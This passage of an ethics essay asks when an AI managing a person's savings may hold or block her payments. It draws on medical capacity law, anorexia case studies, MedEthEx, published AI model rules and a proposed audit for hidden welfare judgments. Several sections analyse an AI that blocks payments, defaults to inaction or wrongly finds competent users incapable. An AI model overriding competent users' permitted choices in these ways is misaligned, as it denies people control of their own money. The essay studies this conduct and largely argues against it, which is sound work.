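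Knowing what she would have chosen is difficult. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates, either chosen by the patient or next of kin, correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences in 68% of cases. An AI with years of her messages might do better, but it would need to separate her views from the ones it had encouraged.

She could make the prediction unnecessary by leaving instructions. While she is well, she might tell the AI that if she has been awake for three nights, it should hold any payment above £5,000 for a week and ring her sister. An advance directive in medicine similarly records which treatments a patient would refuse. Under English law, a valid and applicable advance refusal of treatment is binding, but for decisions about money she would need to appoint an attorney. Her instruction to the AI is a private arrangement that she can cancel while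 she has capacity, so if she tells it at 3 a.m. to forget the plan, it still has to judge whether she has the capacity to cancel it.

Advance directives also raise a deeper problem when a person's values have changed. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease. He imagined that she had signed a document years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He thought others should follow it, because it expressed her considered view of her life as a whole.

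Agnieszka Jaworska disagreed about many patients like Margo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people with mid-stage Alzheimer's can remain "valuers". They may be too confused and forgetful to make treatment decisions, yet still care about things in a way that should guide the people deciding for them. A former teacher might be unable to follow a medical study but still value contributing to research. Others can handle the details and, within reason, help her take part. Her current values would count for more than a directive she wrote before the illness.

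Jaworska's argument is weaker for mania. A person with dementia won't return to her former values, while the woman in version C may be well in a few weeks and horrified by what she did. Still, if she has wanted for years to back a young company, her attorney could send £3,000 and hold back the rest. The encyclopedia gives practical reasons for such restraint. Forcing treatment on a patient can make it less effective and destroy trust she will need later. Similarly, a woman whose AI blocks everything may stop using it before her next episode.

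These standards apply only when capacity is the problem. If she is merely uninformed, the AI should tell her the missing fact, and if somebody is threatening her, the remedy is to remove the threat. English law makes a similar distinction. *DL v A Local Authority* (2012) concerned elderly parents and their controlling son. The Court of Appeal confirmed that the High Court can protect adults who fall outside the Mental Capacity Act but cannot decide freely because of coercion or undue influence. The court emphasised helping such people regain the ability to decide for themselves.

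### A rule that a program learned

In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, with Chris Armen, built MedEthEx, an early program for choosing between two of these responses. When a patient rejected a recommended treatment, it advised the health worker whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program represented each option by three scores from −2 to +2, showing how far it satisfied or violated the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. The Andersons gave it cases where they thought the right answer was clear, and it searched for a rule that would reproduce those answers. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, and the worker should accept his decision. If he refuses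 out of an irrational fear of medicine, the worker should try again to change his mind.

The program used only four of the 18 possible combinations of ratings to find a rule that gave the right answer for the other 14. The rule was to challenge a patient's refusal if the decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or mean losing a great benefit.

The rule, like Feinberg's, requires both a defect in the choice and a danger to the person choosing. It doesn't permit further pressure on a patient who refuses a life-saving drug with full autonomy, or on a confused patient who turns down a drug that would have helped only a little. But "not fully autonomous" describes nearly every decision anyone makes. That standard is reasonable for raising the subject again, since the patient loses very little by hearing the doctor out, but it would be terrible for blocking a payment.

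The Andersons later applied the method to a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and must decide when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer, such as a doctor. In MedEthEx, however, human users judged how autonomous a refusal was and how much harm would follow. The program learned how to combine those judgements, which is easier than making them.

### What AI companies tell their models

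The published rules for today's assistants are broader. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude discusses legal activities that are dangerous only to the person asking for help. It says Claude should weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. If Claude objects to a task, Anthropic prefers that it raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. The constitution also says that the moment before a destructive action is usually the best time to pause for human confirmation. Claude would therefore mostly stay in the upper half of the table of responses.

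OpenAI starts from a similar respect for autonomy. Partly to avoid being paternalistic, the October 2025 version of its Model Spec places as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority, where a user can override them by implying what she wants. Users cannot change the rules at the "root" level, which cover direct physical harm to people. When a risky activity endangers only the user, the model has to balance her autonomy against facilitating harm. It should generally answer questions about legal activities unless there is a substantial risk of death or of severe, lasting injury.

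Anthropic and OpenAI would treat most risky choices alike, but they handle exceptions differently. Anthropic says it generally favours autonomy and leaves the exceptions to Claude's judgement. OpenAI adds a limit based on how bad the outcome could be, which applies to well-informed adults as much as to confused ones. This limit works like a welfare floor, but it governs only what the model will help with and doesn't authorise the model to stop anybody.

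Some of OpenAI's rules do address the user's mental state. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. This would help an AI talk to the woman in version C, but it doesn't settle whether to send her money. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to version B. For users aged 13 to 17, the model should put prevention and early intervention first when there is a credible risk, and encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults.

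OpenAI's September 2025 rules for agents matter more for payments. An agent may act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted, much as a consultant works within a contract. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. An AI that followed these rules would not ring the woman's sister unless the woman had agreed, and it would warn her that it probably couldn't get the £80,000 back.

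Under one of OpenAI's tie-breaking rules, a model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. For a chatbot, inaction means not answering, but for an AI that controls somebody's accounts, it means leaving the money where it is. A rule meant to keep the model from doing harm could then override the person's choice by default.

### How people react to assistants that overstep

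Users may accept less intervention than designers expect, or accept it for different reasons. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study with 305 people and 23 everyday scenarios in which assistants varied in how much initiative they took. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions.

In the study, "soft" seems to describe how gently the assistant acts, whereas for Feinberg it describes whose choices one may interfere with. The study is therefore better evidence about which responses an assistant should try first than about when it should intervene. It suggests that people will tolerate an assistant that informs them or asks them questions much more readily than one that acts alone, but its everyday scenarios can't show whether they would feel the same after a fraudster had nearly taken their savings.

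People resisted fully autonomous actions even though they did not always see them as reducing their autonomy. Mihale-Wilson concludes that the line between help and interference must stay visible to users. An AI that holds a payment should at least tell the woman that it has done so, why, when the hold will end, and how she can challenge it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly explains that the company publishes its rules because people need to understand why an AI treats them as it does in order to question it.

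### A response for each version of the savings case

In version A, the AI should tell the woman once that she may lose everything and probably can't get the money back, and ask whether she wants to send it all tonight. It can offer to wait until morning. If she doesn't want to wait, it should send the £80,000.

In version B, the AI should hold the payment while she checks the company register. If she still believes the fraudster, it should keep holding the payment and give the case to her bank, which has the legal power to delay it and staff who deal with fraud every day. This block is the easiest to defend, because it rests on a fact anyone can verify and ends once her mistake is corrected.

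In version C, the AI can reasonably hold the payment until the next day if it has seen signs of mania, and it may ring her sister if she agreed to that while well. If the second conversation shows that she can weigh the loss, or leaves real doubt about whether she can, the AI should send the money. If she clearly can't, it should keep holding the payment while her attorney or the court decides, and test her again as the episode passes. If nobody has authority to act for her, the AI could decline to send the money itself, but it shouldn't take over her finances.

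The threat in Version D makes her choice plainly non-voluntary, but this version needs the most care because a visible block could put her in danger from her partner, who may be reading the screen. The AI should try to reach her privately, through a channel she chose beforehand, and ask what she wants. She may want the police, a delay that looks like a routine bank check, or for the money to go through because that is the safest way to get out of the house tonight. She has capacity, so the AI should follow her private answer, even if that means sending the £80,000. If it can't reach her, a short hold with a neutral explanation is probably its best option, and it should drop the hold if she signals that waiting is making things worse.

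## Checking whether the test hides a judgment about welfare

In version C of the savings case, the AI should keep holding the £80,000 only if the woman clearly can't weigh the possible loss. A sceptic might reply that nobody would have examined her reasoning if she had wanted to put the money into a savings account. On this view, the AI stops her because it expects the venture to ruin her, and "she can't weigh the loss" is a polite way of saying so. If the sceptic is right, the soft-paternalist trigger is really a welfare floor.

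### Three roles for welfare

Societies test capacity partly to protect welfare, because some people would come to harm if nobody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a society that valued only free choice would not bother to assess capacity, and would honour any choice a patient could express.

Harm to a person's welfare can also be evidence that her choice was non-voluntary, uninformed or made without capacity. If a careful saver suddenly gives everything away, the harm she faces is a reason to suspect one of these problems and check for it. If the check finds none, the harm is no longer a reason for suspicion.

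Or welfare can be a criterion of capacity, so that the harm itself counts against her however well she reasoned.

| Role of welfare | What it means for the transfer | If her reasoning proves sound |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company built the test to protect customers who can't protect themselves | The AI sends the money |
| Evidence | The likely loss makes the AI look harder at how she decided | The AI sends the money |
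| Criterion | The likely loss is part of what makes her incapable | The AI may still stop her |

The test becomes a welfare standard only when harm to welfare is itself a criterion, not when it is evidence that the choice fails some other criterion. In practice the two are easy to confuse, since both make an assessor more likely to find against a harmful choice. The difference appears as the assessor learns more about how the person decided, because harm then matters less and less if it was only evidence, but as much as before if it is a criterion.

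Value neutrality is the requirement that nobody be found to lack capacity merely for having unusual or unpopular values. It was a response to doctors who often assumed that patients who rejected beneficial treatment were incapable, and treated them anyway. It rules out welfare as a criterion for capacity, at least where the assessor decides what counts as welfare, but it permits the other two roles for welfare.

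### Where a judgment about welfare can slip in

A judgment about welfare can enter before the test, in the decision about whom to test. The review *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* notes that a seriously ill patient's refusal of a potentially life-saving treatment can put her ability to decide in question. Because no test is free of error, choosing whom to test in this way can do harm even if the test itself is fair. Suppose a test wrongly fails 5% of capable people, and 1,000 capable customers want to send their savings to a venture while another 1,000 want to keep theirs. An AI that tests only the first group will wrongly stop 50 people in that group and nobody in the second.

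A judgment about welfare can also enter through the list of facts a person has to understand. If a designer lists ten ways a venture can fail and no reasons to back it, the woman has to master the case against her own choice. A fairer list would include what she gives up by keeping the money, such as the chance to do something she has wanted to do for years.

"Appreciating" and "weighing" leave more room for a hidden judgment about welfare. *First, do no harm*, a paper about anorexia, observes that patients are often good at listing the risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment but fail to appreciate how the information applies to them. That may well be true of many patients, but an assessor who relies on it should be able to describe a patient who does appreciate the information and still refuses. If she can't, she is testing for agreement. "Weighing" is similarly ambiguous. A woman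 who considers the loss of her savings and gives it less weight than her adviser would has still weighed it, as the test requires. She would not have weighed it if she had never considered it.

Lastly, an assessor may treat a value as a symptom. Most people feel there is a difference between someone with a religious conviction who would rather die than accept a blood transfusion and someone with anorexia who would rather die than gain weight. Philosophers and psychiatrists have spent about twenty years trying to explain it.

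### Ten patients who valued thinness above life

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten female patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and gave them the MacCAT-T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the patients understood and reasoned roughly as well as healthy people. Most of them also meant to keep losing weight. They said being thin mattered more than family, friends, education, work and even life. One said that she hadn't really wanted to die, "it's just I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing".

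*But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, shows how much the scores had missed. Patients could do well on the test even though anorexia had complicated effects on their concentration, beliefs and thinking, and even though they described changes in their values and their sense of who they were.

Some patients with anorexia fail the standard capacity test, the MacCAT-T. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity, while the MacCAT-T put 43 in the first group and 25 in the second. The totals are close, but they don't show whether the two methods picked out the same women. They make it hard to maintain that the illness always removes capacity, or that the standard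 test never detects a problem.

The difficult cases are patients who pass the test. Many people are sure that a young woman starving herself to death for the sake of her weight can't really be deciding for herself. If they are sure only because of what she has chosen, their judgment isn't value-neutral, so theorists have looked for something else that could support it.

#### Values that come from an illness

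Tan and her colleagues suggested that the patients' values are pathological because the disorder produces them. A Jehovah's Witness's values don't come from an illness, so this would explain why doctors may respect the Witness's refusal but not the patients'.

The encyclopedia raises three difficulties. The first is that a value's origin in an illness doesn't show that it damages decision-making. The second is that every patient with anorexia has these values, so all of them would lack capacity to refuse treatment, and the diagnosis would determine capacity, which a functional test is meant to determine. The third concerns the word "produces". Psychiatrists define anorexia by its symptoms, which include an intense desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia produces the desire comes close to saying that the desire produces itself.

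Patients' own accounts don't divide neatly into healthy and pathological values either. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, all eight patients interviewed described the illness as in some way expressing their principles, and seven also said it sabotaged what they valued.

#### Kim's ability to value

Scott Kim proposed a test that avoids judging what a patient values. He would ask whether the values behind her decision are authentically hers or she is acting out of character. If they seem out of character, he would ask whether the change began with a mental disorder or some event in the illness. A patient who stopped taking antidepressants three weeks ago and began wanting to die soon afterwards would raise both concerns. Kim would not conclude from this alone that she lacks capacity.

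Kim's test suits a sudden change in an adult with a long history. It works badly for anorexia, which often begins before a girl has settled values to compare with the new ones. Some patients also regard the illness as essential to who they are, so an assessor who relied on authenticity would have to overrule them about their own identity. People also change their minds for good reasons. A patient who has had one course of chemotherapy may refuse another because she now knows what it is like, and from outside this can look very like a change caused by illness. Because Kim is cautious about such mistakes, many of the patients who prompted the search for a new test would pass his.

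Testing for authenticity may also reintroduce the assessor's own values. In experiments published in 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to see the traits they approve of as part of someone's "true self". An assessor deciding which of a patient's wishes is authentic may therefore choose the one the assessor would like the patient to have.

*The ability to value*, a later paper with a similar name, examines conflict between a patient's values without judging the values themselves. A patient may value being thin and also not want to die or suffer the physical effects of starvation. The paper accepts that conflict alone proves little, because most people feel torn when facing a hard decision. A defect would have to lie in how the patient deals with the conflict, for example if she stops considering her wish to live whenever food is in front of her.

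#### A feeling as strong as an illusion

Hope, Tan and others later offered an explanation that I think a process test could use; it compares anorexia to an optical illusion.

A patient may know that she is dangerously thin and still have an overwhelming sense that she is fat, just as a stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. When she decides about treatment, the feeling influences her more than the knowledge does. Her doctor then asks for a reason, and the only logical one she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. Hope and his colleagues doubt that she clearly held this preference before the conversation. She may have constructed it to satisfy the doctor.

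If this is what happens, something has gone wrong in how she chooses, and an assessor can say so without judging whether life matters more than thinness. But it is hard to tell her apart from a patient who means what she says. It would help to talk with her repeatedly and to ask what she wants when nobody is offering her food, but the encyclopedia describes the main problems as unresolved.

#### The patient who feared electroconvulsive therapy

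Culver and Gert's depressed patient raises the same difficulty, though her values are not unusual. She is too frightened of electroconvulsive therapy to accept it. Because she once agreed to the treatment, one could argue that fear has temporarily changed her priorities. This would be hard to show, and her refusal would still fit what she cares about most at the moment.

Culver and Gert's appeal to the judgement of most reasonable people makes harm a criterion of capacity. They hoped this standard would still stop doctors from overruling every patient who disagreed with them. It probably would protect a Jehovah's Witness, since many people now accept that religious believers refuse some treatments. It gives less protection to someone whose values have no organised following, such as the woman in version A.

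### Whether any assessment can be neutral about values

Hass (2022), in *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, argues that neutrality is impossible. People set up a procedure to promote something they value, and a rule that didn't serve that value in some way would be pointless. Defenders of process tests reply that the process can still be neutral about the patient's values, even if it rests on values of its own. Hass answers that the two sets of values can't be kept apart, because a rule that requires the assessor to ignore what the patient cares about gives the values behind the rule priority over hers. Hass adds that ignoring her values may have grave consequences.

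This shows that a capacity test has an evaluative purpose and that using one is a moral decision, but not that the assessor has to rank the patient's values. A football referee's commitment to fair play may well decide the match, but she can enforce the rules without judging which team is better. Value neutrality similarly requires the assessor to give the same verdict to two people who reason equally well towards opposite choices.

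Hass also discusses a patient with severe, lifelong but treatable depression who refuses treatment for an early cancer, saying the cancer will free them from the depression. Hass argues that anyone deciding what to do must judge either that the refusal is a mistake about the patient's own good or that it isn't, with "no value-free third way". But a doctor can think a refusal is a terrible mistake and still respect it, because the decision belongs to the patient. The judge in Ms B's case separated the question of whether her refusal was a mistake from the question of whether to respect it.

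Hass's objections to authenticity are better. A test for consistency over time rests on an unstated judgment that consistency is valuable. Serious illness sometimes gives people a moment of clarity in which they abandon values that were killing them, and they could fail such a test because they changed. Kim also asks whether a disorder caused the change, which would usually protect these patients. It would not help the depressed patient with cancer, whose lifelong despair counts as authentic because it is consistent. Hass has found a hidden value judgment in one proposed criterion, but this doesn't show that the requirement to understand what an operation involves also contains one.

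Hass also describes a patient with lifelong alcohol dependence who is in withdrawal and asks to leave hospital, despite knowing it would be better to stay for treatment of a dangerous liver disease. He argues that withdrawal has damaged the patient's reasoning too badly for the request to count as autonomous. This claim is about how the patient made the decision, so an assessor could investigate it without deciding how much sobriety is worth.

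### The case for process tests

Defenders of process tests can therefore admit that the tests exist to protect people, that harm often prompts their use, and that patients must understand the facts about harm to pass. C, the Broadmoor patient with the gangrenous foot, had to understand that he might die, but he did not have to agree that dying was worse than losing the foot.

A person can also dispute a finding about process. If an AI tells the woman that she doesn't understand what happens to her money when the company fails, she can show that she does by explaining it, ask for a clearer account or find another assessor. If it tells her that her choice is too harmful for a capable person to make, she can only choose something else.

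The tests let some troubling choices through. A defender can honestly respond either by improving the account of the decision-making process, as the comparison with an illusion tries to do, or by accepting that some people make terrible decisions competently. Theorists who start out certain that a patient must be incapable, and then look for a theory to match, have already let the outcome of the choice decide whether the patient has capacity.

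Assessors will sometimes misuse a process test to stop choices they dislike. That is a mistake by the test's own standard, and a court or an auditor can correct it. But an official who stops a competent adult under a welfare floor has applied the rule properly. This difference would remain even if misuse were common, though a designer would then have much less reason to trust the test.

### Hawkins's serious prudential mistakes

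In *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, Hawkins (2023) openly gives welfare a limited role in the test. She co-wrote the encyclopedia's article on capacity, and her proposal is meant to solve the problems that article describes.

One of Hawkins's cases is Terence, a young man who developed anorexia two years ago. He knows he is ill, extremely thin and likely to die, and says he would rather die than gain weight. Another is Donna, an artist in her fifties with diabetes, who came willingly to hospital for a leg amputation. Her husband then told her he was leaving her for someone else. She now refuses even routine antibiotics, although she has good friends, work she enjoys and a record of recovering from depression. Terence and Donna both have the four standard abilities. In Hawkins's telling, doctors accept both refusals and both patients die.

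Hawkins thinks that neither had capacity. She redefines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. A patient with all four abilities would still lack it if, and only if, two further conditions hold:

1. There is good evidence that she is making a serious prudential mistake now.
2. She has a condition known to make people more likely than usual to make prudential mistakes.

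A serious prudential mistake is an irrevocable choice of something much worse for the person than another easily available option. Choosing death is an example if the rest of her life would have contained significantly more good than bad.

Hawkins relies on three things that nearly every theory treats as relevant to welfare, without trying to settle what welfare is: happiness in the sense of a positive outlook on life, engagement with the people and projects that matter to the person, and suffering. Several trained assessors would have to interpret all three from the patient's point of view and justify their judgement to one another. If they couldn't agree that the patient was making a serious mistake, the decision would remain hers.

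This gives different results for patients with the same illness. Terence has a good chance of full recovery, so he is probably giving up years that he would have been glad to live. Someone who has been ill for decades may have little prospect of recovery and a poor quality of life. Her refusal isn't clearly a mistake, so Hawkins would count her as competent.

Hawkins concedes that her proposal violates value neutrality as people usually understand it. She argues that it still respects the reasons for the rule, which are to keep doctors from imposing their own values and to leave people free to make mistakes. Much of this protection comes from the second condition. The woman in version A has no relevant condition, so she could still send her savings. The proposal is therefore much narrower than a welfare floor.

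Among people who do have such a condition, though, welfare has become a criterion. Terence and the patient who has been ill for decades might say the same things and reason the same way, yet Terence would lose the right to decide because his prospects are better. One could defend his better prospects as a reason to treat him, but they are an odd basis for judging his abilities.

Hawkins would judge a choice by how the person is likely to see its consequences as she lives with them. Some research supports giving weight to later views. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women and noted earlier research suggesting that patients can change their minds about compulsion in retrospect. But people who go on to live well don't always approve of having been overridden. In 1973 an explosion burned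 about 65% of Dax Cowart's body. He repeatedly asked to die, and a psychiatrist judged that he had capacity, but his doctors treated him anyway. He became a lawyer and married, but still maintained that they should have let him refuse treatment.

In *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) read Hawkins's cases differently, proposing that Terence and Donna trouble us because their decisions don't reflect who they really are. In their own research, American participants read about a character with substantial cognitive decline who expressed a preference about treatment. Most would have followed the preference, and they tended to do so when they thought the character was still his or her true self. Cognitive ability may therefore matter less to ordinary people than it does in law. These findings describe people's opinions, however, and if people's idea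 of a true self depends on what they approve of, that idea is a poor basis for a neutral test.

### The dispute over harmful choices

In 2022 Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young argued that assessors should sometimes judge a person incapable of making a decision because of how harmful the decision is. Their article drew replies in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. In *The Nature of Harm*, Schantz and Fox call this position externalism because it makes competence depend partly on something outside the person's thinking.

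Schantz and Fox take the proposal to mean that harm is evidence against competence, which many defenders of process tests could accept. Hawkins takes it to make harmfulness a ground for finding someone incompetent, and objects that without her second condition it would restrict people's freedom too much. An assessor could test which reading she was following by asking what would change her mind. If a long and lucid conversation with the patient would change it, she was treating harm as evidence.

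Even the milder reading requires someone to recognise harm. Schantz and Fox object that philosophers have argued about the nature of harm for fifty years and still understand it poorly. Johal, Finnerty and Parsons (2022), in *"Harmful" Choices and Subjectivity*, also oppose an externalist approach. *Against Over-Protectionism* (2022), like Pugh, would require clearer evidence for riskier decisions but not stricter criteria, which keeps harm out of the definition. The practical danger for an AI is mistaking a harmless choice for a harmful one. A transfer that looks ruinous in a woman's bank records might be a loan to a brother who has always repaid her.

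### Overriding openly

Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, would abandon the concept, at least as a guide to ethics. Modern medicine treats respect for autonomous decisions as more important than nearly everything else, so a doctor who thinks she ought to overrule a patient has to find that the patient lacks capacity. Fogal and Schwan argue that this obscures the real justification for overruling the patient. They would have practitioners measure autonomy differently and then address the ethical considerations directly.

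Being open about the reason for an override helps the person whose choice is overridden. If an AI stops the woman in version A and records that she lacked capacity, she may spend weeks proving that she understood the venture, which was never the real issue, and the record could affect how her bank treats her. If it instead records that she understood everything but would have been left destitute, she can dispute whether she would have been, and whether that is any of the company's business.

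Having to present a welfare judgment as a finding of incapacity does restrain assessors a little. An assessor who must point to a missing ability will sometimes look for one, fail to find it and let the choice stand. She wouldn't need to look if she had an open power to overrule competent people. But a designer who wants that power for a few extreme cases should write it down as an exception with its own limits, and call it hard paternalism, rather than stretch the meaning of "weigh", which would give the AI the same power without those limits.

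### What surveys and judgments show

Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave a written case to 53 physicians in Japan, 85 in Britain and 85 in the United States who treated eating disorders. In Japan, 23% believed that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32% in Britain and 35% in the United States. Those who believed this put significantly more emphasis on pathological values. So physicians disagree about which values are symptoms, and this disagreement is associated with their views about capacity. The survey can't show whether a physician infers from the patient's values that she lacks capacity, or first decides that she lacks it and then cites her values in support.

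In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 56% of respondents moderately or strongly agreed that the illness compromises an adolescent's competence to make treatment decisions, and 72% agreed that refusals come from the illness and don't fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. While 40% thought that patients with mild anorexia could reason properly about treatment, only 8% thought so of patients with severe anorexia. These views aren't necessarily biased, because starvation can affect the brain, but they suggest that when many psychiatrists meet a patient who refuses treatment, they already have a view about whether the refusal comes from the patient or the illness.

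English judgments raise a similar worry. In a 2012 case, Mr Justice Peter Jackson acknowledged that someone with severe anorexia may be in a Catch-22, because by deciding not to eat she proves that she lacks the capacity to decide. He still found that the woman's obsessive fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the arguments for and against eating, which is at least a finding about how she made the decision. *How should the law determine capacity to refuse treatment for anorexia?* (2019) argues that one court's reasoning was circular, so that anyone with the diagnosis would be found to lack capacity. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the same criticism and a complaint that assessors disregard patients' reasoning.

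Nat Davies, a member of the public, noticed this pattern while observing a 2024 hearing about a woman called Pam. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes Davies, who was struck by how eloquently Pam put her case and how much difficulty the psychiatrists had showing why she lacked capacity. Davies wondered whether any patient with anorexia could pass the capacity test. The article replies that anorexia profoundly affects thinking about food and weight but leaves other thinking, such as about money, relatively intact. This explains how an articulate person could lack capacity for one decision, but it doesn't quite answer Davies, who was asking what a refusal of food made with capacity would look like.

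A finding of incapacity does not always lead to forced treatment. Cave and Tan (2017), in *Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa in the Court of Protection*, discuss five cases in which the court had to consider both capacity and best interests, and in which it was doubtful whether more hospital treatment would work. Judges can therefore take a patient's poor prospects into account when deciding what is in her best interests, without having to find that she has capacity.

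None of this evidence isolates the effect of the patients' choices on the verdicts. The physicians read about patients refusing treatment, and the judges heard from patients refusing food. Isolating that effect would require showing them the same reasoning with a different choice at the end.

### An audit for hidden welfare judgments

An AI's designer could easily run that experiment by collecting 200 conversations in which a person considers putting her savings into a venture, then writing each one in two versions. Both versions have the same facts, questions and considerations, and only the conclusion differs. In one, the person says, "I'd have to work until I'm seventy, but I've wanted to do this for years," and sends the money. In the other, she says, "I've wanted to do this for years, but I'd have to work until I'm seventy," and keeps it. The AI assesses each version in a separate session.

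Suppose it finds incapacity in 42 of the 200 conversations when the woman sends the money and in 12 when she keeps it. Pair by pair, the results might look like this:

| Verdict on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Capable in both versions | 156 |
| Incapable in both versions | 10 |
| Incapable only when she sends the money | 32 |
| Incapable only when she keeps the money | 2 |

The verdict changed in 34 pairs, 32 in one direction and 2 in the other. If the AI were merely inconsistent, the changes should have gone each way about equally often, and the odds of a split this uneven would be less than one in ten million. The two failure rates were 21% and 6%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If a service tested 10,000 similar people who wanted to send their savings, about 1,500 would fail because of what they had chosen.

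The designer can then find out whether the AI treats harm as evidence of incapacity or as a criterion for it by repeating the audit with much longer conversations that leave little doubt about how the woman reasoned. If the gap shrinks from 15 points to 1, the AI was using her choice to fill in what it didn't know about her reasoning. That may be reasonable, though it should have asked more questions before deciding. If the gap is still 15 points, the AI is counting harm as part of incapacity, regardless of its instructions.

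Two variations would catch other problems. In the first, the woman sends the money in both versions, but a note added to the file records that the venture later failed in one and tripled in value in the other. Nobody could have known the outcome when she decided, so it should make no difference. In the second, the designer changes what the woman cares about and keeps the cost and her reasoning the same. She might want to back a young company, give the money to her church or restore an old boat. If the AI passes her when she gives to her church but fails her when she restores a boat, it is probably treating unfamiliar values as signs of incapacity.

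The stakes must match within each pair, because changing the amount of money would change which facts are relevant, and a designer who has deliberately adopted a sliding scale should expect stricter verdicts on larger sums. Independent readers who don't know the purpose of the audit should confirm that the reasoning in each pair is equally good. The designer must separately check whom the AI chooses to test and which facts it requires them to understand, because the audit starts after both decisions.

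If she finds a large gap, the simplest remedy is to hide the choice from the assessor. One model could talk to the woman, and another could judge her understanding and reasoning from a transcript with her final decision removed. Her decision will sometimes still be obvious from what she says. The assessor also needs to see her choice to judge whether it follows from her reasons, but it could do this after its other verdicts are recorded and can no longer be revised.

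## Comparing the trigger with a welfare floor

Even if an audit showed that an AI's capacity test contained no hidden judgment about welfare, the trigger might still be the worse rule. Its supporters may think it more principled than a welfare floor, which could mean any of four things:

- It needs no contested view of what is good for people.
- Its line is not arbitrary.
- It treats like cases alike.
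- The AI can justify it to the person it overrides.

### Judging both rules by the four standards

The trigger depends less on a contested view of the good than a welfare floor does. An AI needs some idea of harm to decide which choices to examine and how sure it must be about them. But once it has found that the woman in version A is informed, free and capable, its opinion of how she should live has no further effect. Under a floor, whether her choice stands depends on somebody's opinion of how much security she needs.

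The trigger has no such advantage in drawing a line. If the floor is £6,000, the AI may stop a payment that leaves her £5,999 but not one that leaves her £6,001. The trigger likewise sets a cutoff on a continuous scale of voluntariness, and *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (Grill 2010) argues that this has peculiar results. Suppose a woman tries to kill herself, and her choice falls just short of voluntary enough. Saving her life is then an overwhelming reason to stop her. If she learns one more small fact and her choice becomes voluntary enough, that reason no longer counts at all, although hardly anything about her has changed.

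Russ Shafer-Landau writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg's case against paternalism once convinced him but that he is now less sure. One of his doubts also concerns the line between choices that are voluntary enough and those that aren't. According to Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Shafer-Landau points out that voluntariness depends on several factors that come in degrees and can't be measured against one another. For example, no common unit shows whether an exhausted but well-informed man chooses more voluntarily than a rested but slightly misinformed one. The answer can matter a great deal, since Begon's examples of what soft paternalism might permit, once a choice is voluntary enough, include suicide, heroin use and lobotomy.

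A designer could reply by setting a separate minimum for each factor, which avoids adding them up. Doctors do something similar when they keep a patient's scores for understanding, appreciation and reasoning separate. The designer must still choose each minimum, and separate minimums miss people with several mild defects that are serious together. But a welfare floor has the same problem, since health, money and security have no common unit either.

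Grill's own suggestion for anti-paternalists is to drop the sharp line and let a person's good count for more as her choice becomes less voluntary. As a simplified illustration, let *d* be how defective the choice is, from 0 to 1, *H* the harm it threatens and *L* the cost to her liberty of stopping her. The AI would override when

*d* × *H* > *L*

With *L* at 50, overriding a choice requires a threatened harm above 100 if *d* is 0.5, and above 500 if *d* is 0.1. This removes the jump, but hardly anyone's choice has a *d* of exactly zero, so a large enough harm would justify stopping almost anybody, and the rule would end up close to a welfare floor.

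Each rule treats like cases alike by its own standard of which similarities matter. A floor treats the four versions of the savings case the same way, while the trigger treats two people the same way if they decide equally well, however different their losses.

Grill raises two problems for the trigger. Feinberg demands more voluntariness for riskier choices, and a planned suicide is about five times as likely to kill someone as a five-player game of Russian roulette. Feinberg must therefore accept a much less voluntary decision to play the game, although one might expect the person planning suicide to have better reasons. Grill also asks why everyone weighs a young teenager's liberty against her good but Feinberg refuses to weigh an adult's, when the adult may be only slightly more capable. Feinberg's view that parents should keep a child's options open until she can choose among them herself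 is part of an answer. It explains why teenagers have guardians, but not why weighing should stop altogether at one level of ability.

An override is easiest to justify to the person concerned when she has made a mistake. Begon describes the philosopher Jonathan Quong's view that paternalism insults people because it rests on a negative judgement of their ability to pursue their own good. On his account, correcting someone who blamelessly lacks information doesn't insult her in this way, so the fraud victim in version B has little to resent. The woman in version C has more to resent, because the judgement that she can't decide for herself is very negative, though she may agree with it once she is well.

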